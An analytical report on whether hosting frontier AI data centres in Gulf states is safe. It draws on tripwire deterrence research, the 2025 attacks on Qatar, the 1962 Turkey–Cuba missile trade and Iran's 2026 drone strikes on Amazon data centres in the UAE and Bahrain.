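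The Soviet Union had also tested its first atomic bomb, and the communists had won the civil war in China. Reiter and Poast concede that the troop withdrawal was not enough by itself to cause the invasion. They argue from Stalin's continuing worry about American reinforcements that he was thinking more about American strength than American promises. The United States entered the war within days, but the prospect of this had not deterred the invasion because Stalin expected the North to win first.

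Reiter and Poast's other case is Belgium in 1914. Germany's plan depended on crossing Belgium fast enough to defeat France before Russia was ready. The Belgian chief of staff thought the fortress city of Liège needed 60,000 defenders, but it had 25,000 when the Germans arrived. German generals expected Britain to fight but to come too late. Reiter and Poast conclude that a token British force would have changed nothing, while a large one might have prevented the war. The claim about a token force fits the generals' letters and plans well, but the claim about a large one is a guess about a deployment that never happened and that Belgium's neutrality would have made very difficult.

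### How the public reacts to deaths

In *The tripwire effect* (2023), Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested the emotional side of the tripwire on Americans using two kinds of survey experiment. Conjoint experiments randomly vary several features of a scenario to measure how much each one matters, while vignette experiments change only selected details of a short story. They concluded that the tripwire effect is "at best, far weaker" than analysts and policymakers commonly assume.

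The working paper *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) found that attacks on troops modestly increased public support for escalation, and that this increase fitted a wish for revenge better than concern about the country's reputation.

*How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (Hot Air, 2018) reposts an article that gives effect sizes from one such experiment. Respondents read about an attack on another country and said whether they would support American intervention.

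| What respondents read | Change in support for intervention |
|---|---|
| American troops were stationed in the victim country, compared with none | About 3 points higher |
| The victim had an alliance treaty with the United States | About 5 points higher |
| The United Nations Security Council approved | About 5 points higher |
| Success was an even bet, compared with almost certain | About 6 points lower |
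| The operation would probably fail, compared with almost certain success | About 15 points lower |

A few thousand troops raised support by about as much as tens of thousands did. If the 3-point increase applied directly to the invented example, the chance of retaliation abroad would rise from 0.40 to 0.43 and the rival would still strike. Adding a treaty would bring it to 0.48, just short of the threshold. This calculation is crude, since a president doesn't decide by counting supporters, and a small shift in opinion could change a close decision. But the table shows that people care far more about winning than about whether their soldiers were already there.

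Some surveys have found stronger reactions. Reiter and Poast describe one by Michael Tomz in which Americans disapproved more of a president for backing down from a threat against an invader if the first fighting had killed 20 Americans. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found a similar effect in Britain with the deaths of four pilots. In both surveys the leader had already made an explicit threat. Deaths may therefore increase disapproval of a broken promise even if they don't create much demand for war when there was no promise.

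The dissertation *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018) defends the older view, arguing that even a small force ties the defender's hands because nationalism works in every country. Real funerals on the news may indeed produce more anger than a hypothetical story, but real deaths can also turn people against a war. *Losing on the Home Front* found that battlefield deaths increased the demand for withdrawal. It used surveys of 26,776 people in nine countries with troops in Afghanistan, where the timing of the interviews was unrelated to the timing of the deaths. Those countries had been fighting for years, though, so the result is weaker evidence about the first day of a war.

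### Treaties, stationed weapons and troops that can fight

If a few troops add little, a sponsor might try to show its commitment with a stronger signal, such as deploying nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser's *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014) tests whether states that hosted another country's nuclear weapons between 1950 and 2000 were attacked less often than other states. Their summary for a general audience, *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), counts 23 publicly known deployments since 1945.

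Formal alliances with nuclear states reduced the likelihood of attack, but stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory had no measurable additional effect. Great powers don't choose their allies at random, and they may send weapons to the allies in most danger, which would hide some of the benefit. With only 23 deployments, a modest effect would also be hard to detect. The finding is still a useful warning for a sponsor that expects the presence of valuable American equipment to deter an attacker.

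Erik Gartzke and Koji Kagotani's *Being There* (2017) did find a benefit from stationing forces on the ally's soil. It compared where the United States had placed its military capabilities since the Second World War. Deterrence failed less often for allies with a larger share of those forces on their own territory, and more often when the forces were nearby but not on it. The two findings are compatible because Gartzke and Kagotani measured American military strength, which can change the outcome of a battle, while a stored nuclear bomb mostly serves as a signal.

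Allies seem to prefer forces that can fight. The political scientists Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg asked defence experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe about four kinds of support: tripwires, fighting forces, short-lived demonstrations such as exercises, and forces kept offshore. The experts felt safest with fighting forces in their country, such as a permanent base or a large ground deployment.

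Mastro, in *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, replies that this may not apply to Asia, where China is much stronger than the United States' other opponents. She also argues that a force is a tripwire because it is in danger, whatever its size, and that nobody can judge a force's capability without looking at the enemy's. Both points apply to the Gulf, where a base that seemed strong in 2020 might not be strong against thousands of cheap drones.

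The experts' answers measure reassurance, or how safe the ally feels, but the rival may judge the protection differently. A host that feels safe may also take more risks, because it expects its protector to rescue it. In *Rethinking Reassurance*, an essay written during Trump's first term, Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg suggested using unmanned weapons and offshore forces in place of vulnerable soldiers. That reduces the protector's losses, but by Schelling's reasoning it also removes the people whose deaths would bring the protector into the war.

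### A data centre as a tripwire

Even a very large data centre needs at most a few hundred permanent staff. In the Gulf, many of them would come from South Asia or other third countries, and an attack at night might kill a handful of Americans or none. If the public is moved by a desire for revenge, as Musgrave and Ward's experiments suggest, the destruction of chips will move it much less than the deaths of soldiers.

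Unlike a garrison, a large data centre costs billions of dollars and is backed by some of the most influential companies in America, which would press the US government to respond. The government might also decide that it had to act to protect other American sites. These are reasons to expect some retaliation, but the government would still be weighing its interests, and it may decide that damage to a building doesn't justify a war.

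The site's owner can also weaken the tripwire unintentionally. Any responsible company would evacuate its employees at the first serious warning, and software can keep much of the site running with a small crew. An attack would then probably kill fewer people. Schelling had in mind an attack that kills enough troops to push their government to respond.

A fait accompli is also easier to achieve against a data centre than against a country. Kim Il Sung expected to need several days to conquer South Korea, and he would then have had to hold it. An attacker that only wants to stop a training run needs a few minutes, and retaliation would not restore the destroyed chips. The sponsor would have to fight to protect future sites after losing the one it had promised to protect.

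Covert sabotage is even harder to deter because a government must identify the saboteur before it can retaliate. If it has a 0.5 chance of identifying the saboteur and a 0.6 chance of then retaliating, the overall chance of retaliation is 0.3. The rival's expected loss is 6, compared with 12 for an open missile strike on the same site with troops present. A sponsor could therefore deter an open strike but fail to deter sabotage.

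A data centre on its own is a weak tripwire. A nearby base with thousands of soldiers, like the one in Qatar, might be a better tripwire.

### Qatar, attacked twice in 2025

Two states attacked Qatar within three months in 2025, although it hosts Al Udeid, the largest American base in the Middle East. The base, outside Doha, has about 10,000 military personnel, more than the American garrison in Berlin that Schelling admired. According to JURIST's *Trump announces formal US commitment to Qatar*, President Biden had also named Qatar a non-NATO ally in 2022, a status that brings military and economic privileges.

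The first attack came on 23 June, when Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid itself, a day after the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran claimed that six of its 14 missiles hit, while Qatar said it had intercepted 13 and one got through. Nobody died. Iran had given notice of the attack, and the Americans had already moved most of their aircraft and people away. Trump thanked Iran for the warning, did not retaliate, and announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel.

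The base didn't prevent the attack and was the reason for it, since Iran wanted an American target within range. But the threat of retaliation probably influenced how Iran struck. Iran warned its enemy and killed nobody, which let it claim revenge at home while keeping *p*, the chance of an American response, low enough that even a modest political gain met the condition. A rival could similarly strike a data centre when it was nearly empty.

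On 9 September, Israeli aircraft struck a building in Doha where leaders of Hamas, the Palestinian armed group, were considering a ceasefire proposal. The strike killed a Qatari security officer and several members of Hamas, though Hamas said its leaders had survived. Trump said he had learned of the strike too late to stop it. Qatar's air defences had dealt with most of Iran's missiles but did not stop Israel's.

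Al Udeid was never likely to deter Israel, the closest American partner in the region. No Israeli leader would have expected American forces to strike back, so *p* was close to zero. Extended deterrence works only against states that the protector is willing to fight. A sponsor should therefore check whether any possible attacker is also a partner of the protector.

Missile defence protected Qatar more in June than the threat of revenge did. If Qatar's count is right, one missile in 14 got through. At that rate, an attacker would need to fire ten missiles for a slightly better than even chance of a hit. An attack that large would cost more and be harder to pass off as a gesture. If Iran's count is right, two missiles would give an attacker about a 67% chance of a hit. Neither count comes from a surprise attack, so a sponsor should expect a defence to do worse than it did in Qatar.

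### The American guarantee to Qatar

On 29 September, Trump responded to the Israeli strike by signing an order that promised to protect Qatar. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, apologised to Qatar by telephone from the White House the same day. *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (Federal Register, 2025) makes it American policy to guarantee Qatar's security and territory against external attack. Under the order, the United States will treat an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security, and will respond with "all lawful and appropriate measures", including diplomatic, economic and, if necessary, military ones. The order also requires American officials to maintain joint plans with Qatar for a quick response.

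Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Qatar welcomes the signing of the U.S. President's executive order* (2025), called the order an important step in the defence partnership. CSIS's *Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* describes such an explicit guarantee as unprecedented for an Arab country but easy for the next president to reverse. PBS's *Trump signs an executive order vowing to defend Qatar* noted that the order's weight was unclear.

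The wording of Qatar's guarantee is not unusually weak, since the American treaty with Japan also describes an attack as dangerous to America's own peace and safety and leaves the response to its constitutional process. But the Senate approved that treaty, and a later president cannot cancel it by signing a new order, as one could with Qatar's guarantee. Fuhrmann and Sechser found that formal alliances deter, so Qatar's guarantee may not have the same effect. A promise that can end with one presidency is poorly suited to protecting a data centre that its owner expects to use for twelve years or more.

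Five months after the order, Iran attacked Qatar again. It launched missiles on 28 February 2026, hours after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. On 2 March a drone attack on Ras Laffan, Qatar's gas-processing centre, led the state energy company to stop producing liquefied natural gas. Two days later a ballistic missile hit Al Udeid.

Iran's attack was a clear failure to protect Qatar, but it is a poor test of the guarantee. The Americans were already bombing Iran, so Iran had little left to lose by hitting one more American partner. If striking Qatar was worth 10 to Iran, and retaliation would add only 5 to the harm it was already suffering, then even a 0.9 chance of retaliation meant an expected loss of 4.5, far below the gain. Iran also struck Gulf states that had no such order. The guarantee might have worked better against a rival at peace with the United States, but the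 war doesn't show whether it would have.

A sponsor can learn more from the circumstances than from the order's wording. When the protector chose to go to war, it removed the threat that was supposed to protect its host, and the host could not stop it. A data centre in Abu Dhabi faces the same problem, and Qatar's guarantee does not cover the UAE. Even in Qatar, the guarantee applies only to an "armed attack". A missile strike on a cooling plant clearly qualifies, but sabotage of the same plant by a bribed technician or a computer worm might not.

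## Judging whether the move provokes a crisis: Cuba and Turkey in 1962

A protector can endanger its host by placing something there that a rival finds threatening. By early 1962 the United States had nuclear missiles in Italy and Turkey. That year the Soviet Union secretly sent its own to Cuba, and the two powers came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. They settled the crisis partly by trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, without first asking either host.

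### American missiles in Turkey

The American missiles, called Jupiters, were meant to reassure NATO after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957. Most allies did not want them, and Turkey became a candidate only after other countries, particularly France, had refused. General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, thought that a site so near the Soviet border would provoke Moscow, as Seydi (2010) explains in *Turkish American Relations and the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

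Italy took 30 Jupiter missiles and Turkey took 15. *Jupiter SM-78 Weapon System*, a programme history, gives their design range as 1,500 miles (about 2,400 km). That was enough to reach Moscow from the Turkish site near Izmir. Each warhead was nearly a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. American law kept the warheads in American custody, while Turkish crews trained to operate the missiles.

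The Turkish historian Nur Bilge Criss (1997) writes in *Strategic nuclear missiles in Turkey* that the Turkish government saw the Jupiter missiles as a deterrent, a mark of status and a way to keep American aid. The United States provided $234 million of the $359 million in foreign aid that Turkey received in 1958. The project's codename was İbrahim II, a dark joke about an Ottoman sultan with a reputation for madness. Turkish newspapers called the missiles "rockets" and rarely mentioned that they were nuclear. A Turkish admiral told Criss that he and other officers in Washington had sent home many reports on the dangers, but he later found none of them in the files.

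President Eisenhower also had doubts, and wondered how Americans would feel about Soviet missiles in Mexico. In February 1961 a congressional committee advised against starting construction in Turkey because a Soviet surprise attack would probably destroy the missiles before they could be launched. President Kennedy went ahead anyway, as his officials thought cancelling would look weak so soon after his bruising summit with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The Turkish foreign minister also objected to cancelling because parliament had only just approved Turkey's share of the cost. Kennedy later ordered a study of removing the Jupiters but never ordered their removal, according to Hangar47's review of *The Other Missiles of October*.

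### Why exposed missiles invite attack

The Jupiter missiles stood in the open at fixed sites, and their crews had to load liquid fuel before launch. The 15 in Turkey were at five launch positions, three at each, so five Soviet warheads could have destroyed them all. If the Soviets did not strike them first, the missiles could have hit up to 15 Soviet targets. A Soviet commander would therefore have had a strong reason to fire first in a severe crisis.

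American commanders also had a reason to hurry, because Jupiters that stayed on the ground would probably be lost. The Soviets could see this and would fear an early American launch. Each side's fear that the other would strike first therefore gave it more reason to strike first itself. The Jupiters' targets made this worse because they included bomber bases and military control centres (National Security Archive, 2023), which a state would attack to limit the other side's ability to strike back.

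The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963), the heads of the American armed forces, described the Jupiter as "relatively vulnerable". Dean Rusk, Kennedy's Secretary of State, recalled joking about which way the missiles would fly. The United States was putting Polaris missiles on submarines, which the Soviets could not easily find. The Soviets therefore gained little by attacking first, and a submarine's crew had no need to rush to launch.

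The Soviet Union never attacked the Jupiters during their year and a half in service. Their vulnerability was dangerous mainly during a crisis that had started for other reasons.

### Soviet missiles in Cuba

Khrushchev decided in May 1962 to send nuclear missiles to Cuba. A year earlier, Fidel Castro's government had defeated an American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs. Castro wanted to announce the agreement, but Khrushchev insisted on secrecy until the missiles were in place.

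| | American missiles in Italy and Turkey | Soviet missiles in Cuba |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 30 in Italy and 15 in Turkey | 36 medium-range missiles for 24 launchers; another 24 longer-range missiles never arrived |
| Range | About 2,400 km | About 2,000 km; 4,500 km for the longer-range type |
| Readiness | Italy by June 1961, Turkey by March 1962 | Some by 20 October 1962, all 24 launchers about a week later |
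| Who held the warheads | American troops | Soviet troops |
| Protection from attack | Fixed sites in the open | Field sites in the open |
| Disclosure | Public agreement, secret details | Secret, with official denials |

The medium-range missiles could reach Washington. An American U-2 spy plane photographed them on 14 October. The CIA could judge the threat partly because Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel, had given it secret information. By 20 October American intelligence thought 16 missiles could be fired about 18 hours after an order.

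The secrecy did much to turn the deployment into a crisis. Attorney General Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that Soviet "duplicity" had been a major reason for the American response, as he recorded in his *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* (1962). Six weeks earlier Dobrynin, whom Moscow had probably misled, had assured him that there were no long-range missiles in Cuba and would be none.

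Because the Soviet deployment was secret, Washington also faced a deadline. It discovered the missiles while crews were still preparing them, so its options would get worse with each day it waited. American generals wanted to bomb the sites before all of them were ready.

It is harder to say whether the United States would have accepted an open deployment. Kennedy had publicly warned in September against offensive missiles in Cuba, so he might have confronted the Soviet Union anyway. But the argument would probably have started before the missiles sailed, when Khrushchev could still have backed down with little political damage. The Soviet Union had known about the Jupiters from the beginning and responded with threatening notes and a proposal for a Balkans without nuclear weapons. But it was a much weaker nuclear power than the United States and had fewer ways to respond.

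On the first day of the crisis, Kennedy compared the Soviet deployment in Cuba to the United States suddenly putting missiles in Turkey. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, pointed out that the United States had already put missiles there.

### Turkey becomes part of the bargain

Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, calling it a quarantine because a blockade is an act of war. Three days later, according to the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, only Soviet tankers still seemed to be heading for Cuba. But the blockade could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, and work on the sites continued.

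Khrushchev's private letter of 26 October offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba (History News Network). The next morning he publicly demanded that the United States also "remove its analogous means from Turkey" (Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, 2012). That day a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot.

The dispute over Cuba, in which Turkey had no part, had now put Turkey in danger. The Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, warned that if the United States attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union would probably retaliate elsewhere, particularly while the Jupiter missiles were still in Turkey. Kennedy considered telling the Turks how much danger they were in but decided against it. The Turkish government had publicly rejected a missile trade without knowing that the president was seriously considering one. The American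 ambassador in Ankara, Raymond Hare, saw a good case for removing the missiles but warned that the Turks must not think their ally was trading away their interests to appease an enemy.

Robert Kennedy met Soviet ambassador Dobrynin that evening, and the two men left different accounts. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* that when he asked about Turkey, Kennedy replied that the president saw no "unsurmountable difficulties" but needed four or five months to withdraw the missiles. The president could say nothing in public, Kennedy added, because NATO had approved the bases and a unilateral announcement would split the alliance.

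Robert Kennedy's *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962) claims that he ruled out any "quid pro quo". The typed text says he mentioned four or five months, but someone crossed that sentence out by hand. Dobrynin's version is more credible. Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted in 1989 that he had altered Robert Kennedy's memoir to hide the deal.

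Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba, and then sent President Kennedy a letter that put the American promise about Turkey in writing. Robert Kennedy asked Dobrynin to take the letter back. Dobrynin's *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin to the USSR Foreign* (1962) reports that Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding but said such a document could do "irreparable harm" to his political career. He could offer only his word as a guarantee. The Soviet Union relied on a personal promise, as Britain had with Roosevelt's at Hyde Park, but this time the Americans kept it within months.

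### How Turkey and Italy lost their missiles

Only nine American officials, not including Vice President Lyndon Johnson, knew of the promise, according to Burr and Nuti in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Those who knew had to persuade Turkey to give up the missiles without saying why. They decided to describe the change as modernisation, with Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean replacing the Jupiters. They also removed the Italian Jupiters, because removing only the Turkish ones would have made the deal easier to spot.

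In December McNamara told the Turkish defence minister, İlhami Sancar, that the Jupiters were obsolete and dangerous. Sancar feared that Turkey would be left in a state of "aloneness". The Italian prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, asked Kennedy and McNamara whether there had been a deal, and both denied it. Few Italian leaders believed them. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, reported from Rome that "almost everyone" he met suspected a trade.

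Washington refused Turkey's request to put Turkish crews on the Polaris submarines but gave it some compensation. The United States reversed planned cuts in military aid and sped up delivery of F-104 fighter-bombers, which made Taiwan wait six months longer for its own. Turkish officers at NATO headquarters were to help choose Polaris targets, and a Polaris submarine visited Izmir in April 1963. The US Air Force took down the last Jupiter missile in Turkey on 24 April, about a month later than Robert Kennedy had estimated. Kennedy had given the NATO council's procedures as a reason for delay, but most council members learned of the withdrawal from the press.

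Philip Nash's *The Other Missiles of October* (1997) finds that the removal made Turkey and the rest of NATO safer, because Polaris was far better at surviving an attack. Nash still holds that the United States went behind its allies' backs and "bartered away part of that security" for its own benefit. Both judgements can be true. Turkey gave up a poor weapon and got better protection, but another government made that decision during a crisis that could have brought nuclear weapons down on Turkish cities.

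Criss thinks the secrecy was unnecessary. The Turkish prime minister, İsmet İnönü, was an experienced diplomat who had kept Turkey out of most of the Second World War, and she argues that he might have offered to remove the missiles himself if Kennedy had confided in him. This is possible, but the Turkish military was still resisting the removal months after the crisis. Kennedy would also have needed İnönü's answer within days.

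The deception did the United States more harm later. In 1964 President Johnson warned İnönü that NATO might not defend Turkey if its actions in Cyprus led to a Soviet attack. Rumours of the missile trade were spreading at about the same time, and the Turkish left cited both as proof that the Americans were unreliable. In 1970 İnönü told parliament that his government had learned of the deal in 1963. Criss concludes that the affair was one of several causes of division in Turkish politics, and by 1970 Turkey was making the use of its bases subject to its own political decisions.

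### How Cuba lost its missiles

Castro learned of the Soviet withdrawal from the news. Two days earlier he had urged Khrushchev to use nuclear weapons first if the Americans invaded, which alarmed Khrushchev and gave him another reason to settle quickly. Their interests differed most when the danger was greatest, because Castro faced an invasion that might destroy his government, while Khrushchev was trying to avoid a war that would destroy the Soviet Union.

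Castro refused to let United Nations inspectors into Cuba, so the Americans counted the departing missiles from the air, and Soviet crews uncovered them on deck. In November the Soviet Union gave in to American demands to withdraw its light bombers. It then removed short-range nuclear weapons that Washington did not know were there, although Castro had wanted to keep them. He later said he learned about the Turkish side of the bargain only when he visited the Soviet Union in 1963.

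Cuba did get something from the settlement. The United States never formalised its promise not to invade, because Cuba had not allowed inspections, but it kept the promise for the rest of the Cold War. Soviet aid continued, and in February 1963 Kennedy said that 17,000 Soviet troops were still on the island.

The United States compensated Turkey because it needed Turkish cooperation to remove the missiles without a public quarrel. The Soviet Union controlled its own missiles and warheads, so Castro could delay inspections but could not keep the weapons. A host's compensation in such a bargain may depend more on whether it can obstruct the withdrawal than on its protector's gratitude.

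### How much the Jupiters influenced Khrushchev

The timing suggests that the Jupiters in Turkey influenced Khrushchev's decision to arm Cuba. The missiles all became operational in March 1962, and he made the decision two months later. He often complained about American missiles across the Black Sea, and wrote in his memoirs that the Americans would now learn how it felt to have enemy missiles pointing at them. Nash thinks Kennedy helped cause the crisis, and Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, holds him partly responsible for putting the missiles in Turkey.

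But Khrushchev did not mention Turkey in his letter of 26 October. He added it a day later, after the American columnist Walter Lippmann had publicly suggested a trade. According to the National Security Archive, his memoirs call the promise to remove the Jupiters "symbolic" because the missiles were already obsolete. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the order of his demands shows what he thought he could get in a frightening week, which may differ from what he had wanted in May.

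Khrushchev said he put missiles in Cuba mainly to protect it, and several Soviet officials later supported his account. He had good reason to worry, since the United States was running a secret sabotage campaign there after the Bay of Pigs. But Soviet troops with short-range weapons or a public defence treaty might have deterred an invasion, while missiles that could reach Washington made an American attack more likely.

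In the 1999 edition of *Essence of Decision*, Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow put more weight on the nuclear balance and on Khrushchev's wish to force the Western powers out of Berlin. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles at home that could reach the United States, while the United States had nearly 200 that could reach the Soviet Union, not counting those on submarines. The 40 launchers planned for Cuba would have roughly doubled the Soviet number, far more cheaply than building new missiles at home.

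The nuclear balance best explains why Khrushchev sent long-range missiles, and the threat to Castro explains why he could send them to Cuba. He might well have done the same without the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. But the Jupiters gave him a grievance, a precedent that made the American position look hypocritical, and a concession to ask for when he needed a way out. A sponsor should therefore consider whether it would object if a rival made the same kind of deployment near the sponsor's territory.

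### Comparing a data centre with a missile base

A data centre is in several ways less provocative than a Jupiter missile. It can't destroy a city in minutes, so neither side has to decide within minutes whether to strike. It may also do mostly civilian work, which would make an attack on it hard to justify to other countries.

An AI project's distance from a rival matters less than a missile's. The Jupiter missiles had to be in Europe to reach their targets, but a model trained in Abu Dhabi is no more dangerous to China or Iran than the same model trained in Texas. Moving the work closer to a rival therefore shouldn't provoke it much. However, the move can make the site easier to attack without giving the sponsor any military advantage.

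The comparison is more worrying if the site is training a model that could give its owner a lasting advantage. The 40 launchers planned for Cuba would have narrowed a gap that the Soviet Union later closed in other ways. A rival that believes Hendrycks and colleagues would fear a gap it could never close. The rival would also face a deadline, as the United States did in October 1962, because a strike is most useful before the model is finished and copied elsewhere. The dangerous period could last months, which at least leaves time for talks.

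A sponsor can reduce the value of such a strike by regularly copying the partly trained model home, so that an attacker destroys chips but little of the training. The saved state of a training run may be several times larger than the finished model, but a fast connection could still send it overnight. A strict cap on outgoing traffic, which slows theft, would also stop these copies, so the sponsor would need a separate, closely guarded connection for them.

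Sponsors could hardly hide a gigawatt data centre the way the Soviet Union tried to hide its missiles, since satellites can see the buildings and power lines. But sponsors can hide what the chips are used for. A site described as commercial might secretly train military models, or a model far more capable than its owner admits. If a rival found out halfway through, it would have the same reasons for alarm as Washington had in 1962: an official denial, an unfinished project and little time to respond. A sponsor that plans such work should disclose the work's general purpose before construction, when the rival can still object without threatening force. Disclosure may invite sabotage, so the sponsor shouldn't have to publish technical details or exact dates.

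Hosts have the most to learn from Turkey's experience. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit the training of advanced AI, the United States might offer to close or shrink a foreign campus before giving up anything at home. It might tell the host that the data centre was obsolete. A campus full of ageing chips would be especially tempting to trade because the United States would lose little, just as Polaris made the Jupiters easy to give up.

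Such a trade would be harder to verify than the one in 1962. Surveillance aircraft could count missiles on a ship, but nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone. A rival would therefore gain much more from a promise to stop a training run than from a promise to delete the trained model, so the pressure to trade away a foreign site would be greatest while the model was still being trained there.

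Before signing, a host can ask for a contract that requires the sponsor to consult it before offering the site in any negotiation, and that sets the compensation for an early closure. In an emergency the sponsor might ignore the duty to consult, as Kennedy ignored NATO's procedures. The compensation would be harder to avoid if the host already held the money, for example as a deposit that the sponsor gets back over the life of the site.

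## The strikes on Gulf data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which rents computing to companies and governments. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that this was apparently the first military strike on a major cloud company's data centre. In September Amazon said it could not recover part of its UAE operation or any of its Bahrain operation.

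The attacks are good evidence of how easily a data centre can be put out of action for months. They are much weaker evidence of how a rival would treat a project to train the most advanced AI, because Iran hit ordinary commercial sites during an open war.

### What Iran hit, and what it says it hit

AWS calls its operation in each country a region and divides it into availability zones. Each zone has one or more data centres, and Amazon designs the zones so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. The UAE region has three zones.

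| Date in 2026 | Event | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Drones hit two AWS sites in the UAE | Amazon confirmed it |
| 1 or 2 March | A drone strike damages an AWS site in Bahrain | Amazon confirmed the damage and said the drone struck nearby |
| Late March | Drones hit AWS in Bahrain again | Press reports |
| Early April | A second AWS zone in Bahrain goes down | Amazon confirmed the disruption |
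| Early April | Iran threatens Stargate UAE in a video | Published by Iran's armed forces |
| 21 July | Iran says cruise missiles destroyed AWS's Bahrain site | No independent confirmation |
| October | Iranian officials threaten data centres, cables and AI sites | Public statements |
| 30 November | Iran's security chief repeats the threat on CNN | Public statement |

Amazon first said that "objects" had struck one zone and started a fire, and that the fire brigade had cut power to the site, according to 404 Media. It did not confirm drone strikes until nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble.

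Accounts of the strikes differ even on the time of day. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, puts the drones' arrival before sunrise. Amazon put the first hit at about 4:30 am Pacific time, or 4:30 pm in the UAE. Some writers may have mistaken the Pacific time for local time, and Amazon's log is probably the better source.

The more important disagreement between sources is over Bahrain. Amazon said that a drone strike "in close proximity" had damaged its site there, while RUSI blames debris from a nearby strike. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency claimed the attack was deliberate. Amazon would know what hit its building but not what Iran was aiming at, and a drone that narrowly missed would leave the same damage as one aimed at something else. Fars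 made its claim after the strike, when Iran had something to gain from appearing to have chosen the target. Nobody outside Iran can establish whether the first strike was aimed at Amazon, but the later hits make it more likely that Iran was targeting the company by the end of March.

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which operates Iran's missiles, claimed on 21 July that it had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain, but this is also doubtful. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, noted that Bahrain, the United States and Amazon had not commented. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* treats the strike as a fact. According to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, Amazon's September update attributed the loss of its Bahrain region to the damage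 of March and April. The region was already out of service by July, so a successful strike would have added little to the outage.

### The damage and the wait for repairs

The drones damaged the buildings and their power supply, and in some places water used to fight the fires caused more damage. By 3 March at least 25 AWS services were down and at least 34 were running badly, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026). Banking, payment and delivery apps failed across the region. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank said its app was unavailable but did not mention Amazon.

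Amazon's backup design lets customers who spread their work over several zones keep running if they lose one. It failed because Iranian strikes took out two of the three UAE zones within hours or days of each other. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that customers then needed backups in another country, which they were responsible for making themselves.

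Estimates of the recovery time kept getting longer. On 3 March, Fortune (2026) reported an Amazon update on recovery work in the UAE. A month later, Kantrowitz (2026) quoted an internal memo that described zones in Dubai and Bahrain as "hard down" and told staff to give both regions a lower priority. At the end of April, three weeks into a truce, Amazon expected repairs to take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). It also stopped billing customers in the affected regions.

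On 15 September Amazon gave up trying to recover the data that customers had not already moved from one UAE zone and the whole Bahrain region, saying it had tried every method. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports the loss as permanent. Most customers had moved out or restored their systems from backups. Amazon is replacing the UAE equipment but has given no date for reopening, and it has promised more news on Bahrain in early 2027.

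An outage from 1 March to mid-September lasts about 28 weeks. At the Carnegie model's opening rents, a 200 MW AI site earns $82 million a week, so it would lose about $2.3 billion in that time, or between a quarter and two-fifths of what it cost to build. The comparison is rough, because Amazon's buildings were older and smaller, and fighting resumed in July. The length of the outage probably reflects the length of the war as well as the damage to the buildings, but a sponsor can't count on a short war.

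Some Gulf governments could not follow Amazon's advice to move their data abroad. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* points out that their own laws required sensitive public data to stay in the country, where data centres were under attack. The magazine favours a more restrained American foreign policy, which matters when weighing its criticism of Washington, but this point follows from the laws themselves. Laws that keep data in the country to protect it from foreign governments also make it easier for missiles to destroy.

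### Target lists and threats

After the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of what the IRGC considered legitimate targets, including offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. Responsible Statecraft counts 29 technology targets on an IRGC list, while EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) describes a list of 18 companies from late March. The larger number may count places rather than companies. G42, which leads the Abu Dhabi campus, is one of only two non-American companies on the list.

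A few days before the truce of 8 April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. It showed a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not public, but two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked.

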